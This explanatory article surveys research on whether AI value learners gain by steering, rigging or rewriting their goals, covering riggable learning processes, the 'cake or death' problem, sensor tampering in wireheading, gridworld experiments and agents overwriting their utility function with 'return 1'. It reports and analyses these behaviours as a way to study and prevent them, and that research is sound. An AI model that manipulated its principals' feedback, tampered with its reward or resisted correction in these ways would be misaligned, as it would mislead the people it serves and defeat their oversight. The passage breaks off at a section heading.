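# Do agents that learn human values have an incentive to simplify them?

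## What does it mean for an agent to simplify a goal it is learning?

A value learner is an artificial agent that infers what to pursue from evidence about people, such as their choices, ratings or answers, instead of receiving a fixed goal from its designers. Its principal is the person or group it acts for, who may correct it. Researchers study such agents because nobody knows how to write down everything that people care about, and a capable agent with an incomplete list can do damage. But a value learner may also end up with a goal simpler than what its principal values. This can happen by accident, but whether the agent could also have a reason to bring it about is a narrower and harder question.

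### Reward functions, and how an agent learns one

Most of the theory represents a goal as a reward function (or utility function), a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or history, with higher numbers meaning better. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) define it as a function that maps each complete history (everything the agent did and observed from start to finish) to a real number. They compare writing one to designing the scoring system of a game. The designer usually starts with a simple proxy. The agent then finds an unintended behaviour that scores well on the proxy, the designer adds a clause to rule it out, and the cycle repeats.

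For some tasks, it is hard even to start writing a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and it is not clear which function. But people can make scrambled eggs and tell good ones from bad, and designers can use either ability to train the robot.

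In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent learns a reward function from demonstrations. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, assumes the demonstrated behaviour is optimal and looks for the reward function it optimises. Many functions usually fit, and one that gives every outcome zero fits any behaviour at all. Ng and Russell therefore add heuristics that favour a function on which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. One reason to learn a reward function instead of just copying the behaviour, according to *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), is that the agent may have to outperform the people it learns from. Another reason is brevity, which was part of the attraction from early on. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward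 function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

Learning from comparisons needs only judgement. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network then learned a reward function R that predicted the answers, on the assumption that

P(person prefers clip A to clip B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)),

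where R(A) is the total predicted reward over clip A. Meanwhile the agent trained to maximise predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplied new clips. With about an hour of human feedback a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers had no reward function to begin with.

Neither method settles how an agent should act while it is still unsure what its principal wants. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent for that situation. Its designers give it a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about them. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains the procedure, the agent looks through every possible future history and weights each one twice: by how likely its action makes that future, and by how probable each candidate would be if that future came to pass. In symbols, with h for a history and U for a candidate,

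value of action a = Σ P(h | a) × [ Σ P(U | h) × U(h) ],

where the outer sum runs over histories and the inner one over candidates.

Suppose a software agent that looks after a patient at home has two equally probable candidate reward functions. Under one, the patient mainly wants exercise this afternoon, and under the other she mainly wants company. There is time for only one activity, which is worth 10 (an invented number, like the others here) if it is the right one and 0 otherwise, so guessing has an expected value of 5. Asking her first uses up some of the afternoon and reduces the value of the right activity to 9. Asking is still better, with an expected value of 9, because in each future the agent will know which candidate to serve. Dewey's agent thus has a reason to learn. But it weights the candidates in each future by the weights that would hold at the end of that future, so it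 may also prefer some evidence to other evidence. It can act on that preference if the learning process is riggable, meaning that the agent's own policy changes the reward function it can expect to learn.

### Ends, means and the test for an incentive

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal for what it leads to. Agents constantly revise their instrumental goals, which *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) treats as routine. A care assistant that stops booking physiotherapy once the patient walks well has dropped only an instrumental goal, and this kind of simplification is no cause for concern.

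Learners do confuse means with ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, a helpful assistant would look for a healthier ice cream. The paper shows that common methods of reward learning tend to treat the means as valuable in itself, and it gives a three-state example in which even slight confusion is disastrous. The agent spends most of its time in a neutral state and must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state (reward −1) to reach a large prize (reward M). If the learned reward for the intermediate state is as little as M/20, and the neutral state is slow enough to leave, the best policy under the learned reward function is to stay in the unpleasant state forever, which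 is the worst possible result under the true one.

The same distinction shows that a description can be shortened without losing anything. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that much of the apparent complexity of human values consists of means that follow from more basic ends. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because he can infer this from the values of health and bodily integrity. An agent that stored the basic values and derived the rest would hold the same goal in fewer words. Simplification is a concern when it drops or flattens something that the principal values and that cannot be rebuilt from what is left.

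*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a general test for instrumental value. Given the history so far, a model of the environment and the agent's criterion, action a is better than action b by that criterion if taking a and then following some specified rule has a higher expected value than taking b and then following the same rule. By this test, an agent has an incentive to simplify a goal it is learning only if simplifying scores better than the alternative by the agent's current criterion.

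The word "now" means that the agent judges a change of goal by the goal it currently has. Suppose a care assistant values a patient's health, independence and company. If it adopted the goal "no recorded incidents", it would then score close to perfectly, most easily by keeping the patient in bed. But that is a bad result by its current values, so the high score gives it no reason to switch. Bostrom argues that agents will generally want to protect their final goals for this reason, so an incentive to simplify arises only in special circumstances, where the change counts as an improvement under the current goal. The test also depends on the model of the environment, and it doesn't show whether any trained system would recognise the incentive and act on it, which only experiments can settle.

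### Shorter, cheaper, easier

A goal can be "simpler" in at least three senses, and an argument that works for one can fail for another. It can be shorter, meaning that it takes fewer bits to describe given the concepts the agent already has. "Keep her healthy" is short for an agent that has a concept of health but enormously long for a thermostat. A goal can also take less computation to evaluate and plan for, or it can be easier, meaning that the agent can expect to score higher on it.

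Suppose the care assistant has learned that its patient values health, independence and company, and roughly how she trades them off. Here are some goals it might hold instead.

| Goal | Length, against the learned goal | Cost of computing | Ease of scoring well |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded incidents | Much shorter | Low | Easy |
| Maximise total welfare | Much shorter | Very high | Hard |
| Complete a fixed daily checklist of 200 items | Possibly longer | Low | Fairly easy |
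| The learned goal, with a list of days that do not count | Longer | About the same | Easier |

People tend to forget the last row. Every exemption makes a goal longer but also easier to meet, so an agent looking for an easy goal might well choose a more complicated one.

A goal as short as "maximise total welfare" can require a lot of computation. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar. If ingredients tasted the same in every combination, a diner could check them one at a time and take the good ones. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple are each good alone and horrible together. To be sure of finding the best salad by exhaustive search, the diner has to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take about 34 years to check at one a second. Planning a week of care has the same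 structure. Thirty yes-or-no decisions about drugs, outings and visitors, each affecting the value of the others, give about a billion possible plans. Stenseke finds that most of the problems posed by the main ethical theories become intractable in this way, especially when the agent must satisfy the ideal optimally. These are worst-case results, and an agent that accepts a good plan rather than the best one may need far less computation.

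In *Complexity of value*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagines a more extreme case: a very short program that picks out what humans value by re-running whole evolutionary histories until one yields a species like ours. Running it would take more computing power than anyone has, and it shouldn't be run anyway, since it would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent races along the way.

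### Five routes to a simpler goal

An agent that learns from people can influence the evidence it receives. The care assistant might ask about company only on mornings when the patient is sick of visitors, and so conclude that she does not want any. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists other methods, including leading questions and deliberately ambiguous wording.

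An agent with access to its own workings can instead rewrite the goal directly. Bostrom allows for this when part of a utility function takes a lot of storage or processing and will almost never affect a decision.

An agent can save computation by planning with a simpler stand-in for its goal. For example, a patient's assistant might use "no falls this week" for day-to-day scheduling and return to what the patient values when something unusual comes up. This is a working simplification, because the agent keeps the original goal and can consult it. If only the stand-in remains, the result is goal replacement. An observer might not be able to tell the two apart on an ordinary day.

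The agent can also simplify the goal by changing the people whose values it is learning. LessWrong Wiki's *Value learning* mentions an agent rewarded for human happiness that alters human minds until anything makes them happy. More mildly, a care assistant could discourage its patient from going out until she stops wanting to. Its model of her values would then be both simple and accurate, because her values would have become simpler.

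An agent can do all of these things, so it makes sense to ask whether it would gain by doing them. Selection by training is different because it can leave a system with a cruder goal than the designers intended without any agent choosing that goal or standing to gain from it. One possible cause is simplicity bias, the tendency of a learning procedure to settle on simpler solutions among those that fit its data.

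*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) found that learned reward functions can rely on crude substitutes for the true goal. The researchers trained the functions on the true rewards of small games, which should be easier to learn from than noisy human data. In one game, an agent earned a point for reaching and covering a goal block. The learned function appeared instead to output 0 if a goal block was visible anywhere and 1 otherwise. The two rules agree on the training data because an agent standing on the block hides it. When the researchers removed the block, the function gave close to full reward. In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned function relied mostly on the score display, which changes when the player scores, so it could predict reward without representing much else about the game. Agents trained on the goal-block function still did about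 as well as agents trained on the true reward, even after the researchers added a second block. But the researchers point out that an object that erased every goal block would cause the function to give reward when the agent had not reached the goal.

### Why it could matter

The concern assumes that human values need a long description and that a missing piece may go unnoticed. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a just distribution of goods, and doubts that anyone could encode it in a page of code. He adds that if a full specification took 1,000 bytes, the examples people supply might leave 50 of them ambiguous, and those 50 might be the ones that matter. This is an intuition rather than a measurement, and de Font-Reaulx, as we have seen, thinks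 the underlying structure is more compact. But he also thinks that predicting values nobody has expressed gets harder as an agent becomes more capable, because it can then affect more outcomes that nobody has ever reacted to. *Occam's razor* expects agents to surpass human performance and to work too fast for constant supervision. The patient will notice if her visitors stop coming, but she is much less likely to notice that her assistant has dropped a value that has not yet come up. The assistant may be the only one able to compare its current goal with its earlier one.

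## Can an agent gain by steering its learning towards an easier goal?

Learning values differs from learning facts because an agent that is still learning its values already has some, and they guide what it does in the meantime. Armstrong starts from this observation in his 2015 paper, and uses the term "motivated value selection" for an agent using its present values to influence which values it ends up with. Whether the agent gains by this depends on how it scores its own future, and it is surprisingly easy to write a faulty scoring rule.

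### Cake or death

Armstrong's test case is an agent with two candidate goals, baking cakes for people and killing people, each with probability one half. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which goal is right, and it will fully accept the answer.

If both answers are equally likely, the agent ought to ask. It will then either value only cake and make one cake, or value only death and cause three deaths, so its expected score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and causes three deaths, because it can cause more deaths than it can make cakes. Each death counts at half weight, for a score of 1.5. If the designers instead make the agent score every future by the half-and-half values it has today, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking then has an expected value of only 1, compared with 1.5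 for not asking, so the agent prefers not to ask. Armstrong calls this the naive Cake or Death problem. It resembles the goal protection that Bostrom describes, and designers can avoid it by having the agent judge each future by the values it will have in that future, as Dewey's agent does.

That repair allows a subtler problem. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will answer "cake". Under its rules, only the answer itself can change its values, so it is still undecided. Asking leads to one cake and a score of 1, while not asking leads to three deaths and a score of 1.5, so the agent deliberately avoids asking. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, asking would score 3 and not asking would score 1.5. The agent would then give up a good deal to hear an answer it could already predict.

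By its current standard for choosing, the agent has an incentive to steer its learning towards an easier goal. Unlike an agent with a settled goal, it scores each future by whatever goal it will have learned by then, so it counts ending up with an easier goal as an improvement.

Armstrong proposes that an agent's values should follow a rule that already applies to ordinary beliefs. Someone who is sure that tomorrow's forecast will convince her that it is going to rain should believe it today. Likewise, an agent that can foresee the answer "cake" should value cake already. In general, the probability of each candidate goal after any action, averaged over the answers the agent might hear, must equal its probability before. Armstrong calls this conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn, since a probability of 0.5 can jump to 0 or 1, but it must consider the two jumps equally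 likely.

This condition still leaves a gap. Suppose the agent will find out before it acts whether it can make three cakes and one death or the reverse, and both are equally likely. While it remains undecided about values, it will make three of whatever is easy and score 1.5 on average. Suppose a reliable source is about to announce that the right goal is whichever is hard. After hearing this, the agent will make one of the right thing and score 1. It therefore has a reason to avoid hearing the announcement, even though the announcement leaves each goal at a probability of one half. Armstrong closes the gap by requiring the probabilities to stay the same on average conditional on every fact too, such as "cakes are easy". He grants that this requirement may be too strong to be useful and that it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets it.

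An agent that controls its own sensors may be able to steer its learning without anyone's answer. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a chess program that receives a reward signal from a judge and uses it to infer what the judge wants. The program gives probability 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1 and probability 1/3 to one on which losing is worth 1. A neutral result is worth 0 on both. Its best plan is to lose on purpose and rig its sensor to read 1. A reading of 1 after a loss is consistent only with the utility function that favours losing, so the program becomes certain that the judge wanted it to lose and scores the loss as 1. Under its initial beliefs, the expected value of losing was 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3.

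Everitt and Hutter conclude that any scheme for learning values from a signal carries this risk. Their remedy permits an action only if the agent's forecast of the reading it will see afterwards agrees with the forecast implied by its beliefs about what the judge wants. Rigging the sensor usually makes the two forecasts disagree. They prove that under this restriction the agent gains nothing by tampering, and in their example it tries not to lose. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, not an assistant that learns for years.

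### From histories to goals

Armstrong and colleagues turned these examples into a general theory in 2020. Their agent acts and observes in turn for a fixed number of steps, which gives a complete history a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, a probability for each possible environment, and updates those probabilities on what it observes.

A learning process is then any rule that takes a complete history h and returns a probability for each reward function R, written P(R | h). This definition is very permissive. "Pursue what the mother recommended" qualifies, but so does "pursue whatever the agent last wrote on the whiteboard". A policy tells the agent how to choose its next action given the history so far, and the value of a policy is

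V(policy) = Σ P(h | policy) × [ Σ P(R | h) × R(h) ],

which is Dewey's formula with a whole policy in place of a single action. The policy enters only through the probability of each history, but it has two effects there. It changes what happens in the world, which can raise the score on a given reward function. It also changes the evidence, and therefore which reward function does the scoring. An agent that maximises V gains just as much from moving the weight to a generous reward function as from doing better on a strict one.

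Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that limit this. A learning process is uninfluenceable if each environment comes with its own right reward function (or its own probabilities for several), and what the agent learns is simply its best estimate of that fact:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | environment) × P(environment | h).

The agent's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but they cannot change the answer.

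Reward functions assign numbers, so we can average them, and half of one plus half of another is a third reward function. The weaker property, unriggability, requires that from any point in any history, the average of the reward functions the agent might end up with is the same for every policy. Mathematicians call a sequence that behaves like this a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down, though no way of betting gives her an expected gain. Similarly, an unriggable learner's goal can change a lot when it observes something, but no action changes the goal in a direction the agent can predict.

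### The child who asks a parent

The running example is a child who cannot decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent, and that parent's answer settles the matter. Banking is assumed to be the easier career to do well in, so the banker reward function is worth 10 in every history and the doctor reward function is worth 1. The cases below use the same learning rule and differ only in the child's beliefs about the parents.

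| What the child believes | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

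When the parents agree, the right career is a fact about the child's world, and the child can learn it by asking either one. But when the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its reward function by choosing to ask its mother, and doesn't really learn anything from her answer.

In the middle row, asking either parent gives an even chance of each career, so the child cannot shift the average and the process is unriggable. But suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from its mother becomes certain of banking while this world is still possible, so banking would have to be the right career in it. By the same reasoning, medicine would have to be the right career in it if the child asked its father instead. No single fact about the right career fits both answers, so the child's choice of parent helps to determine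 which career is right.

### Giving up reward under every goal

An agent with a riggable learning process can go beyond choosing a convenient goal and take an action that is worse by every reward function it might learn. Armstrong and colleagues show this with the child whose parents will predictably disagree, adding a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be right. By the banker reward function, asking the mother is now worth 9 and asking the father 10. By the doctor reward function, they are worth 0 and 1, so asking the father is better by both. But the child asks its mother, because it compares the 9 it would get as a future banker with the 1 it would get as a future doctor.

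Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy "sacrifices reward with certainty" if some other policy is guaranteed to do better by every reward function the agent might learn. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. This is because a policy that beats another on every one of these reward functions also beats it on any weighted average of them, and in an unriggable process the agent faces the same average whatever it does.

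Their Theorem 7 shows that a learning process is riggable if and only if each of its reward functions can be replaced with another in a way that would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. The replacement must preserve averages, so that the midpoint of two functions goes to the midpoint of their replacements.

The proof constructs a suitable replacement using the last moment at which two actions, a and b, lead to different expected goals. Under the new numbers, the goal expected after a gives 1 to a and 2 to b, while the goal expected after b gives −1 to a and 0 to b. Action b is one point better on each goal. But the agent scores each action by the goal expected after it, so it compares 1 for a with 0 for b and takes a.

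A riggable agent may behave well with the rewards it happens to have, so the theorem does not imply that every riggable learner sacrifices reward. But the designers cannot rely on the learning process to prevent this, because with the same process and some other rewards, the agent would sacrifice reward.

Unriggability does not guarantee good behaviour either. Suppose a coin toss will decide which side an agent plays in a chess game. On heads it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. On tails it plays black and gets a reward of 1 if white does not win. Before the toss, the agent can flip a switch that swaps the two reward functions without changing which side it plays. Each reward function has probability one half whether or not the agent flips the switch, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An agent that wins half its games when it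 tries to win expects a reward of about 0.5 if it leaves the switch alone, and nearly 1 if it flips the switch and plays to lose.

Armstrong found this same gap with the announcement about the hard goal. His stricter condition would rule out the switch, because if the coin lands heads, flipping the switch changes the probability that the agent should want white to win from 1 to 0.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable one, and therefore the same best policies. This offers limited reassurance, because the uninfluenceable process can involve odd goals that nobody would have chosen. Take the child whose parents answer independently. In the equivalent uninfluenceable process, if both parents say "banker", the correct reward function is one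 and a half times the banker reward function minus half the doctor one. If they disagree, it is an even mixture of the two. An agent can therefore meet the formal definition of only discovering facts and still behave as if it had reversed its instructions.

### The gridworld experiments

To see whether a learning algorithm would find these policies, Armstrong and colleagues built the example as a gridworld, a small grid of squares on which an agent moves one step at a time. The father is one step west of the starting square, the mother is two steps east, a pile of money is one step north, and a stethoscope is one step south. The money is worth 10 under the banker reward function, and the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward function. Both reward functions subtract 0.1 for every move, including the step onto the money or the stethoscope.

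Armstrong and colleagues trained two agents in each setup with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates by trial and error how much total reward follows from each action in each situation. They ran the training 1,000 times per setup. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits, and until then it gives each reward function half weight. The counterfactual agent pursues the goal it would have learned by following a fixed default policy of walking straight to the mother. They treat the mother's answer as correct and compute the true scores from it.

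| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, true score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer from both, equally likely to be either | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent's best policy is to ask neither. If it asked its father and then fetched the stethoscope, it would score 0.7. If it stays undecided and goes straight for the money, it counts the 10 at half weight and gives itself a score of 4.9. The doctor reward function gives nothing for the money, so the agent's true score is −0.1, the step penalty. The counterfactual agent goes directly to the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

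When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer that was already certain, then comes back for the money and ends with a reward of 9.5. It could have got 9.9 by going straight to the money, but its learning process gives the banker reward function full weight only after the mother has spoken. The detour lowers its reward by 0.4 under either reward function, so this is another sacrifice of reward with certainty.

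When the answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer than the mother. He disagrees with her half the time, and the agent then fetches the wrong object. This lowers its true score to 2.45, although it believes it is getting 5.2.

This last comparison depends heavily on the stipulated default policy. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been correct and the standard agent's true score would have been the full 5.2. The case in which both parents say "doctor" is stronger evidence, because the agent goes against both of the people it could have learned from.

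The experiments show that an agent can learn to exploit a faulty learning rule through trial and error alone, without foresight or an explicit plan to deceive anyone. But the gridworld has just twelve squares and three possible states of belief, and the researchers wrote the faulty rule by hand, so the experiments do not show how often real training produces such a rule.

### What makes a goal easier?

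In the example, banking counts as easier because its reward is 10 and the doctor's is 1, but those numbers are partly arbitrary. Suppose the designers multiply the doctor reward function by 20. This doesn't change the best policy for someone who only wants to be a doctor, because every option is worth 20 times as much as before. The best policy for a banker doesn't change either. But the child whose parents will disagree now expects 20 from asking the father and 10 from asking the mother, so it asks the father.

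The gridworld agent also changes its behaviour when every number in the doctor reward function, including the penalty for each step, is multiplied by 20. If both parents would say "doctor", asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope is now worth 14, while the agent can get at most 8.95 without asking. The agent that previously refused to learn therefore asks, although the doctor's work is no easier.

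So part of the pull towards an "easier" goal comes from the choice of units, but a pull can remain even if designers put all the goals on one scale. Suppose that each reward function gives 0 for failure and 1 for success, and that the child would succeed as a banker with probability 0.9 and as a doctor with probability 0.3. Asking the mother is then worth 0.9 and asking the father 0.3, so the child is still drawn towards banking. Even a penalty of 0.5 for asking the mother would not change this, since it leaves 0.4 against 0.3. Here "easier" has its everyday meaning, because the child is more likely to succeed at banking.

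The designers could go further and rescale each reward function so that the best result the child can expect is worth 1. An expected 0.9 from banking and an expected 0.3 from medicine would then both count as 1, and the child would no longer care whom it asks. But the designers would have to know in advance how well the agent could do on every candidate goal. If the child later failed to get into medical school, its prospects as a doctor would fall and the incentive to steer towards banking would return. The rescaling also values a small chance of success at a hard goal as much as a good chance at an easy one, and a principal might not agree with that.

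None of this favours the shorter goal, because the value formula has no term for the length of a reward function or the computation needed to evaluate it. "White should win" and "white should not win" are about equally long. In the gridworld, the agent that avoids both parents steers towards a longer goal, since it keeps a half-and-half mixture of two reward functions when it could have had one of them. A care assistant could do the same. Suppose a patient's daughter will say that the patient wants company, and the patient's son will say that she wants company except on weekdays and wet days. A riggable assistant will prefer to ask the son, because his answer is easier to satisfy, even though it is longer.

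An easier goal can also be a shorter one. Suppose the care assistant scores itself by averaging over its patient's health, independence and company, and expects scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 (again, the numbers are invented). Its expected average is about 0.67. If it could steer its learning so that company dropped out, the average would rise to 0.85. Dropping health would shorten the goal just as much but lower the average to 0.55, so the assistant would gain only by dropping the value it serves badly. If it added the three scores instead, dropping company would reduce its total from 2.0 to 1.7, and it would have a reason to keep all three. Whether a riggable learner gains by simplifying its goal in this sense can therefore depend on whether its designers had it average or add its scores, a choice they may barely have thought about.

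### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose the same remedy they gave their counterfactual agent, which they explain with instructions in an envelope. If an agent must pursue whatever goal someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can read the note but cannot affect what the goal is. If it must pursue whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write the note itself. But suppose it must pursue the goal that someone would have written over the next hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still forge a note, but it has no reason to, because it would learn nothing from the forgery about what that person would have written.

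The same idea works for any learning process. The designers fix a default policy, and in each environment the right goal is whatever the process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy:

P(R | environment) = Σ P(h | default policy, environment) × P(R | h).

Since the policy on the right-hand side is the default and not the one the agent chooses, the result is uninfluenceable by construction.

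The agent still has to work out what would have happened, though, and the designers have to choose a default that would have led to the right answer. They must also settle many details in advance. If the default is to ask a parent, for example, the agent needs definitions of "asking" and "parent" that it cannot satisfy in some unintended way. Most importantly, Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process that people can modify at run time is almost certainly riggable. If the people in charge can change what the agent is learning, the agent can usually influence what they change. This is a serious drawback, because being able to correct the agent later was one of the main reasons to have it learn from people.

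Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the counterfactual approach with direct learning, in which the agent treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and everything people tell it as evidence. (They use "uninfluenceable" for learning whose expected result does not depend on the agent's actions, which is closer to what Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable.) They show that either type of agent has a reason to influence people's feedback only to make it more informative, provided that the feedback does not itself affect the state of the world, carries no information about how the world works, and does not directly affect the agent's reward. In ordinary life all three assumptions can fail. For example, a patient who tells her assistant that the stairs are slippery is giving it feedback that also contains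 a fact about the house, which breaks the second assumption.

Even if the assumptions hold, an agent that wants more information can cause harm. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn her preferences. They also point out that an uninfluenceable process removes the agent's incentive to change what it learns but not its incentive to learn it faster, perhaps by unpleasant means.

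Direct learning also requires the designers to specify how people's feedback relates to what they want. The agent cannot learn this relation itself, because it never observes the intended rewards. If the designers get it wrong, the agent may treat a genuine correction as noise. A counterfactual learner can avoid this problem if it can observe the mechanisms behind people's responses and those mechanisms would be the same in the default case, but it can ignore genuine corrections for a different reason. Suppose the care assistant takes its patient on an outing, she falls, and she tells it that she wants no more outings. Under a default policy of staying in and asking her each morning, she would never have fallen and would still want to go out, so a strictly counterfactual assistant would keep planning trips.

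Other ways to remove the incentive to rig have their own drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues show how to repair a riggable process by adding a correction term to the learned reward function after each action, so that the function's expected value doesn't change. But the corrected goal can give negative weight to one of the original goals, in which case the agent might, for example, try to make someone do badly as a doctor.

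Armstrong's 2015 paper takes a more direct route by compensating the agent for each change of goal. When people switch the agent from utility function u to utility function v, it receives

v − (expected v after the switch) + (expected u without it).

If the agent expected 6 from its old goal and expects 2 from the new one, it counts a value of v under the new goal as v − 2 + 6, which is still 6 in expectation. The agent gains nothing by causing the switch or by preventing it, so people can correct it while it runs. But it also has no reason to find out what they want, or to prepare for the goal it is about to receive. Armstrong notes that it would sacrifice anything it might value in the future for a tiny gain now, and that it might not bother to maintain the mechanism that updates its values.

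All the uninfluenceable designs also assume there is a fixed fact about what the principal wants, which may not hold for people whose preferences change and who respond to the agent. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of defining alignment for such people and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the agent too cautious to be useful.

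Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches to recover some of the lost ability to correct the agent. The agent would learn in an uninfluenceable way but plan as if its learning process would never change, so it would have no reason to stop people from changing it. If it began to ignore genuine corrections, people could replace the process with one that returns whatever reward function they had installed. Everitt and colleagues leave it to later work to turn these principles into practical algorithms and test them in environments where tampering is possible.

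## Would an agent rewrite its goal into a simpler one?

The child in the last section had to go through a parent to get an easier goal. An agent that can edit its own program can delete any part of its goal that gives it trouble. Most writers on the subject, however, expect a capable agent to leave its goal unchanged. Their argument holds for only some designs, and it has an awkward consequence for an agent that is still learning its values.

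### Why an agent would keep its goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the standard argument that an agent has a reason to resist changes to its goal. If an agent introduced a mistake into its goal while changing its own software, the mistake would spoil every choice it made afterwards. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagines an agent that loves books. If an arsonist got it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would work against everything it cares about now, so it has a reason to resist.

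An agent may resist a new goal even if that goal isn't a bad one. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a chess robot resists being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. By the same reasoning, a robot that already valued both games would resist being made to value only chess. Goal preservation therefore protects a complicated goal as much as a simple one. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) repeats the argument for an agent that makes paperclips and expects fewer of them if its goal changes. But the paper's theorems are about when an agent with a fixed goal will seize resources, so they don't provide further support for goal preservation.

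An agent might still want to change how it writes its goal down. Omohundro thinks designers may leave the goals of early systems implicit in complicated code, and that the systems will want to state those goals explicitly so that later versions don't lose them by accident. The explicit version, if accurate, could be much shorter than the original without changing the goal.

Omohundro and Bostrom both list cases in which an agent would change its own goal, but few of these changes make the goal simpler. An agent might add a desire for revenge, so that others who can see its goal are afraid to harm it, or a desire to keep its promises, so that they will trade with it. A poor agent might add a desire to promote a company's products in return for payment, and one facing imprisonment might agree to value obeying the law. These additions all make the goal longer. Bostrom also mentions an agent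 that changes its goal because others want it to. They might ask for a simpler goal, perhaps because it would be easier to check, but they could just as well ask for a more complicated one.

Omohundro's oddest case is an agent whose utility is the total time for which its stored utility function equals zero. Its best plan is to overwrite the stored function with zero, though he doubts that anyone would want to build such an agent. Both writers also make an exception for a goal that takes up a lot of storage, but the theorems below assume that storing and computing a goal takes no resources.

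### Three ways to judge a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. At each step in their model, the agent acts on the world and chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. It can keep its current one or pick any other that gives each step a score between 0 and 1. Later scores count for less, so the agent multiplies a score k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1.

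Whether the agent leaves its goal alone depends on two things. The first is whether it scores the future by its current utility function or by whichever one it will have at the time. The second is whether it foresees that a different utility function would change its choices.

| Agent | Scores the future by | Foresees how a rewrite changes its choices? | Attitude to rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Makes no difference | Seeks it |
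| Ignorant | The utility function it has now | No | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The utility function it has now | Yes | Avoids harmful changes |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the program submit a command instead of a move, and that command can replace its utility function with "return 1", which gives the maximum score whatever happens.

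As an invented example, suppose the program plays one game per step, wins 60 per cent of its games, and has a γ of 0.9. A full score at every step is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. After the rewrite, the program would have no reason to play well, so suppose it would win only 1 per cent of its games.

| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of "return 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
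| Realistic | 6 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent would favor the simpler goal because it counts the perfect score it would give itself after the change. The ignorant agent would be indifferent because it expects to keep playing as it does now. The realistic agent would reject the change because it predicts that it would start losing, which is bad by its current goal.

### The agent that chooses "return 1"

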